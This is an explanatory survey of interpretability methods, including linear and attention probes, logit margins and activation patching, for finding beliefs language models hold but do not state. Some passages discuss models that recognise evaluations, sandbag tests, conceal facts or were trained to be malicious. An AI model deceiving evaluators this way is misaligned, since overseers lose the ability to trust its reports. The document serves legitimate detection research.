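# Interpretability methods for detecting beliefs that language models do not report

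## What it means for a model to know something it does not say

A language model is a neural network that continues text. To answer a question, it computes a great many intermediate values, called activations, which its users never see. Those activations sometimes carry information that the answer omits or contradicts. For example, the model may print "No" while a simple classifier applied to the activations behind that answer returns "Yes". Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that studies these internal values and relates them to behaviour. It is motivated partly by doubts about testing models by their outputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that a model that passes a safety evaluation may only have learned to recognise evaluations. The model's answers alone will often not reveal this.

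This raises two questions. How much does inspecting activations add to carefully scoring outputs, which contain more information than the printed text? And when does a measurement of activations justify saying that the model believes something? Both depend on how a model gets from a question to an answer.

### One question from prompt to answer

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tests several open models on a question that, in simplified form, describes an invented world in which smoking prevents lung cancer and asks whether smoking prevents lung cancer there. The right answer is Yes, although everyday knowledge suggests No.

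The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Every layer has two parts, an attention module and a small feed-forward network (an MLP), and each part adds its output to what is already there. If h<sub>ℓ</sub> stands for the vector at one token position after layer ℓ, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

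h<sub>ℓ</sub> = h<sub>ℓ−1</sub> + (attention output of layer ℓ) + (MLP output of layer ℓ).

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because layers add to it rather than overwrite it, whatever an early layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. The stream can therefore contain information that no later part of the model uses.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention module has several heads that work in parallel. At the current position, a head computes a query and compares it with a key at every position up to that point. It converts the matches into weights that sum to one, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the residual stream. In the smoking example, a head at the end of the prompt might place most of its weight on the word "prevents" and bring information from that word forward. The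 MLP, by contrast, transforms each position separately.

After the last layer the model takes the vector h at the final position and compares it with one fixed vector u<sub>i</sub> for every token i in its vocabulary. The dot product h · u<sub>i</sub> is that token's logit, or raw score. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the model either prints the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. For a yes/no question the quantity of interest is the logit margin,

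m = h · (u<sub>Yes</sub> − u<sub>No</sub>) = log p(Yes) − log p(No).

The second equality holds because softmax divides by the same total for every word, and that total cancels. The first matters more because it shows that, of the thousands of directions in which h can vary, only u<sub>Yes</sub> − u<sub>No</sub> affects the choice between the two words. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) concludes more generally that if most directions in the stream are only weakly aligned with the output vectors, measures based on output will undercount what the model computes in those directions.

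All of this describes a single pass through the network. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Each token they write becomes input to the next pass, so the text serves as working memory as well as output. A model can still leave things out of its reasoning, just as it can leave them out of its answer.

### Scoring the answer from outside

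The crudest way to find out what a model knows is to read one sampled answer. This requires only a chat window, and a yes/no question yields one bit of information.

Asking the same question many times yields an estimate of p(Yes). OpenAI's API reference page, *Create chat completion*, lists a maximum of 128 samples per request. With 128 samples, the standard error is at most about 4.4 percentage points, which is good enough when the model gives both answers often but poor for answers it almost never gives. If p(Yes) is 0.001, all 128 samples will be "No" about 88% of the time.

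A forced choice avoids the sampling. The evaluator obtains the probabilities of the two answer tokens and computes p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)), ignoring every other word the model might have produced. This measures something different from a free-text evaluation. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) describes the same benchmark questions in both forms. In the free-text version, the model must write an answer that matches the reference, while in the multiple-choice version it succeeds if it gives the right option the highest probability among those listed. A model can pass the multiple-choice version with an answer it would never have written unprompted.

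The logit margin requires the same access as the forced choice and keeps more detail. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), which used language models as yes/no judges, reports both the margin and the normalised probability, and notes that they rank cases identically except that the probability saturates near 1. Margins of 12 and 16 correspond to probabilities of 0.999994 and 0.9999999, which ordinary rounding would merge. With margins, an evaluator can also move the model's own cut-off from zero, or do without a cut-off and compute the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case whose right answer is Yes has a higher margin than a randomly chosen case whose right answer is No (0.5 is chance).

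Not everyone can obtain these numbers. OpenAI returns log probabilities for at most the 20 likeliest tokens at each position, and support for its parameters varies between models, particularly newer reasoning models. If "Yes" is not among the 20, an evaluator cannot compute the margin. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page, which documents an interface to the Claude models, lists requests for log probabilities as ignored and permits one sample per request, so an outside evaluator using that interface can only collect text and repeat the request. Activations are even harder to obtain, because they require either a model with public weights or the developer's cooperation.

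In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much information is lost at each step of the computation in models that take images as well as text. They showed a model a scene, asked whether it contained an object such as a blue sphere, and trained classifiers to recover other facts about the scene from different parts of the computation. From the residual stream, the classifiers recovered nearly everything, including the colours of objects the question hadn't mentioned. From the logits for "Yes" and "No", they recovered mainly information relevant to the answer, such as visual noise in the image. When the researchers included more of the top logits, the classifiers could also recover the sphere's size and material, in some cases as well as they could from direct projections of the full stream. Showing that only the activations contain some piece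 of information therefore requires comparing them with the logits, not just with the printed answer.

### Four ways to arrive at the same wrong answer

If the model answers "No" about the invented world, it may never have computed the right answer. Perhaps no attention head carried the stipulation forward, or the inference was beyond the model, and it answered "No" because text about smoking and cancer makes that answer likely.

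A model may also have computed the right answer but give the wrong one because of its decision threshold. For example, its margin for Yes over No might be −1 whenever the right answer is Yes and −3 whenever it is No. The model would then print "No" every time and score 50% on a balanced set, the same as guessing, although a cut-off at −2 would recover every answer. Detecting this requires only log probabilities, not interpretability methods. A better cut-off can't always be found, however. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, one model's scores were graded enough for the researchers to fit a cut-off, but two other models had nearly binary scores, which left nothing to tune.

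A third possibility is that the residual stream encodes the answer along directions that the output layer barely uses, so they contribute almost nothing to the margin. In that case, even a perfect record of the logits would show little. Ding and Zhang looked for this by applying the model's output layer directly to an intermediate activation and checking whether the result was already an answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a related case from a task with about 50 candidate values. On trials where the model had printed a wrong value, a classifier trained on the last layer's residual stream picked the correct one 73.9% of the time, against a chance rate of about 2%. The information therefore survived to the end of the network, but this result alone does not show that the output layer failed to use it, because the correct value may have had the second-highest logit,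 just below that of the printed value.

Finally, the model may withhold the answer. Evaluators call deliberate underperformance on a test "sandbagging". But a model also underperforms when the evaluator's prompt is bad at bringing out its abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), in which auditors examined models with artificially hidden abilities, says that telling the two apart would be a significant challenge in a real audit.

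The model prints the same "No" in every case. A printed "Yes" is also ambiguous, because a model can give the correct answer without any recoverable trace of the reasoning that should support it. Ding and Zhang capture this by sorting responses according to both the answer and whether an internal signal is present.

Forced-choice tests are a partial exception to the rule that text cannot separate these cases. Clinical psychologists use them to detect feigned memory loss, on the principle that a person who does not know the answers will score at chance, while a person who scores well below chance must know the answers in order to avoid them. Someone guessing on 100 two-option questions would get 30 or fewer right only about once in 25,000 attempts. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied the idea to small language models told to do badly, and found that they tended to favour answers in certain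 positions instead of avoiding the correct ones. The inference also requires that the model have no other reason to choose the wrong options. On the smoking question, a model that ignored the prompt and recited common knowledge would score far below chance while knowing nothing about the invented world.

### Decodable, used, believed

Most of the internal evidence comes from probes and activation patching. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label, such as the right answer, from a model's activations. In activation patching, researchers copy an activation from one run of the model into another and measure how the output changes.

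A successful probe shows only that information is decodable, meaning that it can be recovered from the activations. A flexible enough probe may compute the answer itself from other information in the activations, or detect a property that merely accompanies the answer in its training examples. The activations of a deterministic model also contain nothing that the prompt and the model's weights do not already determine. *Before the Choice* (2026) concludes from this that the interesting question is how the model organises existing information and whether it uses it, and that any probe needs to be compared with what could be reconstructed from the input alone.

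To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to remove it, or swap it for its opposite, and see whether the output changes. The activations from which a probe reads information most accurately are not always the ones that affect the output. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, probes read the count with high accuracy from the last layer's activations at the objects' positions, yet patching those activations did not change the predictions. In the middle layers, patching changed the predictions even where probes recovered little. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found something similar in language models answering True or False. Many of the components to which a probe gave weight had little influence on the model's answer, though a smaller set influenced both the probe and the answer. When an intervention has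 no effect, the result is hard to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues note, a model may hold the same information in several places, so that removing one copy changes nothing.

Belief asks for more again. One philosophical view, interpretationism, holds that a system has a belief if attributing it, together with a degree of rationality, predicts the system's actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this into a test. They took 500 cases in each of three domains (kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments) and put 16 different requests to the model about every case: state a probability, take a decision, accept or refuse a bet. They then assigned each case a single number z between 0 and 1, standing for the model's degree of belief, and required it to account for all the responses.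 For request j the model's probability of choosing the action that suits a Yes had to follow

logit Pr(a<sub>j</sub> = 1 | z) = α<sub>j</sub> + β<sub>j</sub> · logit(z),

where logit(p) here means log(p / (1 − p)), and α<sub>j</sub> and β<sub>j</sub> are constants for that request. Estimating z from some responses, they predicted the others. For highly capable models the predictions ranked outcomes correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time, and for weaker models much less often.

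The test uses no activations. It looks for a pattern across many uses of the same information, which a single probe reading cannot show. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which aims to separate dishonesty from error, likewise requires consistent answers across related questions before it attributes a belief to a model. Such methods can miss concealment, because a model that hid a fact consistently in all 16 responses would receive a value of z that fits the concealment. Internal evidence could help in such cases. As a working definition, an unreported belief is information that a model holds and uses as true but does not state, and each part of that definition needs its own evidence.

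### Whose belief

Models also track what other people believe. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct a story in which Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. They found that the model links each character to an object and its contents, then retrieves the link when asked what Carla believes. A probe could pick up this representation of Carla's belief, and it would be a mistake to report it as the model's own belief about the cup.

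Role-play makes it harder to tell a model's beliefs from a character's, because the character speaks in the first person. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures and applied truth probes to claims those figures would have accepted, such as the view among Darwin's contemporaries that light travels through an aether. With a suitable prompt, Llama 3.3 70B adopted the identity in every trial. Even fine-tuning on in-character answers raised the probe's score for such falsehoods by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, and the model stood by them under challenge 14% of the time. In models that the researchers had made broadly malicious through further training, the score for falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the models defended false claims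 56% of the time. Role-play still had some effect, since claims the character would have endorsed scored higher than comparable falsehoods the character would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for the probe score and the behaviour together, and they acknowledge that the probe may track how likely a statement is to appear in text.

Even when a model is not playing a character, attributing a belief to "the model" may be too coarse. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason for a while, then separately questioned several continuations of the same reasoning, and found that its beliefs changed meaningfully during deliberation. A reading taken at the end of the prompt may therefore describe a different state from the one that produces the answer several hundred tokens later.

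## How attention probes work and what they measure

A model computes a separate activation for every token at every layer, so anyone training a probe must choose which activations it reads. If the model forms its answer partway through several hundred tokens of reasoning, a probe that reads only the end of the prompt will miss it. An attention probe learns which tokens to read and combines their activations using weights separate from the model's.

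People also use "attention probing" for two other procedures. In one, researchers train a head probe, which is an ordinary probe on the output of a single one of the model's attention heads. In the other, they train nothing and look at the weights that the model's heads place on earlier tokens, often drawn as a heat map.

### From one token to many

The simplest probe is linear. It takes the activation h at one token and one layer and computes

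p = sigmoid(w · h + b),

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Researchers collect activations for examples whose labels they know, then adjust the weights w and the offset b until p is near 1 for one label and near 0 for the other. The model itself does not change. Because a linear probe can only weight and add coordinates, it succeeds only if the activations for the two labels already lie mostly on opposite sides of a flat boundary.

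For a text of many tokens, a researcher can apply this probe to the last token, which has had the chance to receive information from all the others, or to the average of all the activations, which is called mean pooling. An attention probe learns its own weighting. Given activations h<sub>1</sub>, …, h<sub>n</sub> from one layer, it works as follows:

1. It scores each token with a learned vector q, the query: s<sub>j</sub> = q · h<sub>j</sub>.
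2. It turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, using softmax: α<sub>j</sub> = e<sup>s<sub>j</sub></sup> / (e<sup>s<sub>1</sub></sup> + … + e<sup>s<sub>n</sub></sup>).
3. It computes a value for each token with a second learned vector: v · h<sub>j</sub>.
4. It adds up the values in proportion to their weights: z = α<sub>1</sub>(v · h<sub>1</sub>) + … + α<sub>n</sub>(v · h<sub>n</sub>) + b.
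5. It classifies: p = sigmoid(z).

In a simple example, a text has three tokens, each with a two-coordinate activation, and the probe has q = (0, 1), v = (−1, 1) and b = 0.

| Token | Activation | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.09 | −1 | −0.09 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | 2 | 0.67 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |

The pooled score is 1.24, which gives a probability of 0.78. Mean pooling with the same value vector weights each token by one third, which gives a score of 0.33 and a probability of 0.58. Using only the last token gives a score of 0 and a probability of 0.50, which favors neither answer. In a real comparison, researchers would train a separate value vector for each method, so the gaps would usually be smaller.

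EleutherAI, an open research group, published a version of the attention probe with two additions. It has several heads, each with its own query and value vector, and sums their outputs. Each head also has a learned position weight. The head multiplies this weight by each token's position and adds the result to the token's score, which lets it favour early or late tokens. With a position weight of 2 in the example (counting positions from 0), the scores become 0, 4 and 5, the last token gets 73% of the attention weight, and the probability drops to 0.63. As the position weight grows, the attention probe approaches a last-token probe. If the query and position weight are both zero, all tokens get equal weight and the result is mean pooling. EleutherAI starts training with the query at zero, and *ReLope* (2026), which uses an attention probe to predict whether a multimodal model will answer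 correctly, starts with it near zero.

### When learned pooling helps

An attention probe can imitate both mean-pooled and last-token probes, so one might expect it to do at least as well as either. EleutherAI compared them on activations from two small Google models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. Mean-pooled probes generally beat last-token probes on one collection of datasets, which included news topics, product reviews and jailbreak prompts, but the order was reversed on another, called Neurons in a Haystack. On the first collection, an attention probe with eight heads beat mean pooling on most datasets, while one with a single head had mixed results. On the second, even a single head improved on mean pooling, but eight heads were not clearly better than a last-token probe. Mean-pooled probes improved when EleutherAI trained them with a different optimiser from the one it used for the attention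 probes, so the training procedure mattered too. EleutherAI concluded that attention probes mostly match whichever simpler probe suits the dataset. This makes them useful when a researcher doesn't know which simpler probe that is.

The best way to combine information across tokens depends largely on where in a text the property shows. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. Attention probes and mean pooling were among the best methods and performed similarly. Last-token probes were consistently poor, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on all of it. For truthfulness, the opposite seems to hold. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), reading the last token was significantly better than mean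 or max pooling in 8 of 12 comparisons and never significantly worse. Averaging did not reduce performance for sentiment, which runs through a whole review, but it lowered the AUC for truthfulness.

Learned weights can also make a probe worse. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), attention pooling was consistently worse than mean pooling at predicting safety labels. Balancing the two classes in the training data helped substantially but did not close the gap. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that attention probes for cyberattack requests raised too many false alarms on long inputs. Softmax spreads weight thinly over long texts. A token whose score is 2 points above all the others gets 79% of the weight among three tokens, but less than 1% among a thousand. One of Kramár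 and colleagues' replacements uses only the highest-scoring token for each head.

### Reading a head, and reading its weights

Researchers use head probes to locate information within a model. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) gave the model LLaMA-7B questions about common misconceptions, each followed by either a true or a false answer. They trained a separate linear probe for each attention head in every layer, using the head's output vector at the last token to predict whether the answer was true. Many of these probes did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy on validation data.

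A good score for one head shows that its output carries the label at that position. But the head may only be moving information that an earlier layer worked out, and later layers may ignore it. Li and colleagues therefore shifted the outputs of the best heads during generation, which raised the share of truthful answers from a related model, Alpaca, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Deciding whether a head's output also meets criteria for belief requires separate tests. Poor scores for every head separately do not rule out information spread across several heads.

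Inspecting a model's own attention weights requires no labels or training, but the weights may not show which words determined the answer. In the smoking example, a head could put most of its weight on "prevents" even if that word did not determine the answer. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights were often uncorrelated with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could yield equivalent predictions. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the weights in trained text classifiers and concluded that the weights predict importance only noisily. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that this debate largely concerned classifiers, not models that generate text, and that other researchers rejected the strongest reading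 of Jain and Wallace's results.

Attention heat maps can also mislead because they show only each token's weight, whereas a head passes on that weight multiplied by the token's value vector. *C2DLM* (2025) explains that models often place much attention on punctuation and prepositions whose value vectors are very small, so these tokens contribute less than they appear to on the map. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that removing a head and observing the output gives better evidence of the head's importance. However, removal can also push the model into states it would never normally enter.

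An attention probe's weights require the same caution, because they show which tokens the probe uses, and the model may use different ones. The weights are still useful for spotting shortcuts. For example, on a dataset of short biographies, the weights of EleutherAI's probe were concentrated on words related to gender.

### What a high score licenses

A high score shows that this kind of classifier can decode the label from these activations, on data like the test data. Any stronger conclusion requires ruling out several more mundane explanations for the score.

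A probe may score well because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this with probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can solve it only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the second probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo because that probe could learn almost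 any assignment of tags to words.

Selectivity is an imperfect measure because low selectivity could reflect rich activations as well as an overpowered probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a different kind of probe, which scored 74.48% on random tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. One explanation discussed in the paper is that a model's activations may encode the identity of each word, in which case a probe could recover random tags from them too.

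Many studies use a simpler control, shuffling the labels among the examples. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) did this in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* for probes that read story characters' beliefs, and accuracy fell to chance. But if labels are random for each example, nothing learned from the training set applies to the test set, so even a probe that could memorise anything will score at chance on new examples. The control catches errors in the evaluation, such as duplicates shared between training and test data, but it does not measure how much the probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang's random tags do, because the same words come up again in the test set. Bortoletto and colleagues' other control is also more informative about the probe's capacity. They compressed the activations to a few dimensions, leaving the probe far fewer parameters to fit, and it kept most of its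 accuracy.

The best control keeps the suspected shortcut and randomises everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when copied into a run without reasoning. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position, which preserved the advantage of early positions but removed any other relationship between activations and labels. The real probes still beat the control probes by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

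#### Text and output baselines

A probe may also predict no better than a classifier that sees only the words of the prompt. The usual check is to train such a classifier on the same examples, often using word counts. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that must decide whether to intervene or abstain, found that before the model began to reason, probes predicted its decision only modestly better than word counts did. After the reasoning, they did substantially better. Without the word-count comparison, the early result could have been mistaken for proof that the model had already decided, when most of it could be predicted from the prompt.

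The gap between probes and text classifiers is wider on harder test cases. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that identify the capabilities a query calls for, using 220 queries with misleading surface cues. The probes were right about the targeted feature 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers trained on word sequences or sentence embeddings. However, outperforming a text baseline does not show that the text lacks the information, as *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes about its own comparison with 3,072-dimensional embeddings.

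For probes of unreported beliefs, a baseline built from the model's output matters more than one built from the prompt. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) trained a probe to predict which groups of physics problems would expose a model's sensitivity to shortcuts. The probe's AUC was 0.11 higher than that of a predictor using word counts. A predictor using the entropy of the model's output, a measure of its uncertainty, reached an AUC of 0.727. That was only 0.033 below the probe, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 135 groups of problems. On yes/no questions, the corresponding baseline is the logit margin.

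#### Held-out topics and the choice of layer

Randomly splitting data into training and test sets often puts near-copies of the same example in both. Fedzechkina and colleagues, whose probes recovered facts about images, kept all the questions about any one image in the same split. For probes on text, the equivalent is to hold out whole topics or, better, whole datasets. McKenzie and colleagues trained on synthetic conversations and tested on six other datasets. They also discarded training examples that a word-count classifier could label from a few telltale words. Bortoletto and colleagues kept the stories the same but changed the prompt, for instance by adding ten random tokens. They found that changes that didn't affect the meaning could lower a probe's accuracy.

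Probes that read many positions carry an extra risk of leakage, because they can pick up the answer from any one sentence that states it. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, cut each transcript off before the final answer and then checked the remaining reasoning for stated answers. For one model, the leak-free subset had 423 usable transcripts, compared with 2,960 in the full test set.

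A researcher who tries every layer and reports the best test score is using the test data to select the probe, which inflates the score. The problem is worse for probes on individual attention heads because there are more heads than layers to choose from. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, and Li and colleagues had roughly 1,180 validation examples. If every probe were guessing and the examples were independent, the best probe would still score about 55%. Chance therefore cannot explain a score of 83.3%, but it could easily make a useless head look slightly informative. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the layer on the training data. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 this way, and *Why2Speak* chose the layer separately within each training fold, so the test examples never influenced the choice.

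### When the probe assembles the answer

None of these controls addresses the possibility that, by pooling across positions, the probe puts together an answer that the model has not. Sarfati and colleagues present it as an advantage that pooling "recovers signal that no single position retains". This is useful for predicting whether a forecast will be right, but the recovered signal may not reflect what the model believes.

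A probe that combines information from several tokens can compute a conclusion that the model has not. For example, a model might read a medical record to decide whether a patient qualifies for a treatment that requires both an age over 60 and high blood pressure. At one token, its activation records a = 1 if the patient is old enough and 0 otherwise, and at another it records b in the same way for blood pressure. Even if the model has not combined a and b anywhere, a mean-pooled probe can classify every patient correctly by computing (a + b)/2 − 0.75, which is positive only when both conditions hold. If the two conditions are independent and each holds half the time, a classifier that reads only one of the tokens cannot exceed 75% accuracy, which is also the score for always answering No.

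How much a probe can assemble depends on its design. In a single-head attention probe, the weights sum to one and the softmax denominator is positive, so the probe answers Yes exactly when

e<sup>s<sub>1</sub></sup>(v · h<sub>1</sub> + b) + … + e<sup>s<sub>n</sub></sup>(v · h<sub>n</sub> + b) > 0.

In effect, a single head adds up one score per token, and each score depends only on that token's activation. This is enough for the medical example but not for the smoking question, if one token records whether smoking causes or prevents cancer in the invented world and another records which of the two the question asks about. The answer is Yes when they match, and no sum of separate scores can detect a match. Two heads can detect it if one attends to the question's token only when smoking prevents cancer in the invented world, and the other, with its values reversed, attends to that token only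 when smoking causes cancer. Adding heads therefore lets the probe compute more for itself as well as read more from the activations. Hewitt and Liang suspected something similar within a single position. Their more flexible probe tended to mislabel names such as "Environmental Systems" as plural, perhaps because it combined ELMo's separate representations of a plural ending and a proper noun.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used single-head attention probes to predict a reasoning model's final answer before it had finished reasoning. On four-option questions answered by DeepSeek-R1, the attention probe was right 87.98% of the time, compared with 31.85% for a linear probe reading one token at a time and 28.24%, about chance, for an attention probe trained on random labels. They conclude from the random-label result that the attention probe reads out information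 rather than performing separate computation. They chose the layer by its test accuracy, but the attention probe's lead is far too large for that to explain.

The random-label result doesn't show whether the attention probe reads an answer the model already holds or assembles one from pieces. Random labels break the connection between the pieces and the answer, so either kind of probe would fail on them. The linear probe's failure also has two possible explanations. The model may hold its answer at a few tokens whose position varies, which a linear probe applied at every token would mostly miss. Boppana and colleagues favor this explanation. Alternatively, partial evidence for option B may be scattered over a dozen tokens, and only the attention probe adds it up.

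The model's own attention heads also take weighted sums over positions, so if a probe needs only one such sum to reach the answer, the model may be one step away from it and able to produce it when asked. This is a reasonable defense of pooling as evidence of what the model could readily say, but it does not show that the model has already reached a conclusion and is withholding it, as an unreported belief would require.

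Researchers can check whether an attention probe relies on a single token by looking at how concentrated its weights are and applying the value vector to the most heavily weighted token alone, to see whether the prediction stays the same. EleutherAI measured concentration by the entropy of the weights and found that they generally spread out as it added heads, which makes single-head probes easier to check. A probe that takes the maximum score over positions, like one of the variants McKenzie and colleagues tested, cannot combine partial evidence from several positions. If it performs as well as the attention probe, the evidence for each prediction is at one identifiable token, and researchers can replace the activation there to see whether the model's answer changes.

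## How activation patching works and what it measures

If activation patching changes a model's answer, the answer must depend on something that differs between the original activation and its replacement. A probe alone cannot show this dependence. More work is needed to establish what that something is and whether the model was using it before the intervention.

### From two prompts to a score

*PatchLens* (2026) illustrates activation patching with two prompts that differ only in the landmark. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

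1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt, the donor, and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, the recipient, and record the output.
3. Run the recipient again, but at one chosen layer and token overwrite the activation with the one saved from the donor. Later layers then compute from the new value.
4. Compare the output with those of the two unpatched runs.
5. Repeat for other layers and tokens.

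If the patched run shifts toward "Paris", the activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named.

Researchers usually call the run that shows the behaviour of interest "clean" and the other "corrupted", even when nothing is wrong with the second prompt. When they copy from clean to corrupted, they express the result as a restoration score:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

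Suppose the logit margin for "Paris" over "Rome" is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The score is (1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.6, so the patch closed 60% of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. A score of 0 means no change and 1 means full restoration. Scores can fall below 0 if the patch lowers the margin below its corrupted value, or exceed 1 if it raises the margin above its clean value.

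Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit margin to probability or accuracy. Model components add to the residual stream, so their contributions to the margin roughly add up. Raising a logit by 2, by contrast, could raise the probability by 1 percentage point or 40, depending on the starting point. Accuracy would not register a patch that moved the margin from −2 to −0.5, because the answer would still be "Rome". But the margin can also mislead, because a patch that only damaged the model, making the two cities equally likely, would move the margin from −2 to 0 and score 0.4. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each answer's logit separately.

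*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) offers an explanation for why a model still works after a patch overwrites thousands of numbers in the middle of its computation. Zhang and McCoy patched between prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the" and the same text with "actor" in place of "linguist". They approximated each activation as a sum of parts, each of which ties a word to a role such as subject or object. From this approximation they calculated the difference that swapping the subject should make, and used it in place of a second run. For OLMo-2-13B, the resulting scores correlated at 0.9998 with those from ordinary patching. On such simple sentences, then, a patch behaves much like changing only one word in one role.

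### Restoring an answer and breaking it

Copying clean activations into the corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run, which they call noising, tests whether the clean activations being replaced were necessary to maintain it. They stress that one is not simply the reverse of the other.

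In the medical example, suppose one head records whether a patient is over 60, a second records whether the patient has high blood pressure, and a third combines the two into an answer. The clean patient meets both conditions and the corrupted patient meets neither. If the treatment requires both, restoring the age head alone doesn't change the answer, because the blood pressure condition is still unmet. Breaking the age head alone doesn't change the answer either if one condition is enough, because the patient still qualifies through high blood pressure.

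| Rule | Heads that restore "Yes" when copied from clean to corrupted | Heads that break "Yes" when copied from corrupted to clean |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions required | Only the combining head | Any of the three |
| Either condition is enough | Any of the three | Only the combining head |

A researcher who patches in only one direction could therefore miss two of the three heads.

Sufficiency is also easy to achieve in late layers, because their activations already contain the results of earlier ones. At the extreme, replacing the whole residual stream at the final position after the last layer always gives a score of exactly 1, since the model computes its next token from that state alone. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses this patch as a fixed reference for others, but its score does not show where the model worked out the answer.

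### How much to replace

A patch to the whole residual stream at one token overwrites everything the model has accumulated there. A patch to one attention head changes only that head's output. Path patching is narrower, because it changes the input to only one later component and gives the others the original value. It can show whether head A affects the output through head B, or directly with B only amplifying the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with the residual stream and then narrowing down.

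Researchers can also patch a single direction within an activation. If w is a vector of length 1, the patched activation is

h<sub>patched</sub> = h<sub>recipient</sub> + (w · h<sub>donor</sub> − w · h<sub>recipient</sub>) w.

Patching along a direction w gives the recipient the donor's value along w and leaves everything perpendicular to w unchanged. The direction can come from a probe, in which case the patch tests whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead trains the direction so that patching it produces the desired answer.

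Two related methods, erasure and steering, do not require a donor run. Erasure removes the component of an activation h along a unit vector w, giving h − (w · h) w, so a linear probe that reads w can no longer separate examples. Steering adds a chosen vector v, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. Often v is the difference between the average activations for two groups of prompts. Li and colleagues made Alpaca more truthful by steering attention heads, and Anthropic has steered its Claude models.

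For example, suppose w = (1, 0), the recipient activation is (2, 7) and the donor activation is (5, 1). Patching along w gives (5, 7), erasing w gives (0, 7), and steering along w with α = 10 gives (12, 7). The 5 comes from a real run, but the model may never produce a 0 or a 12 in that coordinate. Removing a whole component by setting it to zero can also create values the model never produces. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it slightly more principled to replace the component with its average over a dataset, and they generally prefer patching to either method.

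### The prompt pair sets the question

Patching can detect only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" locates where the model handles the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian translation locates where it represents the language. Neither pair will reveal components that respond only to the answer being a place, because the answer is a place in both prompts.

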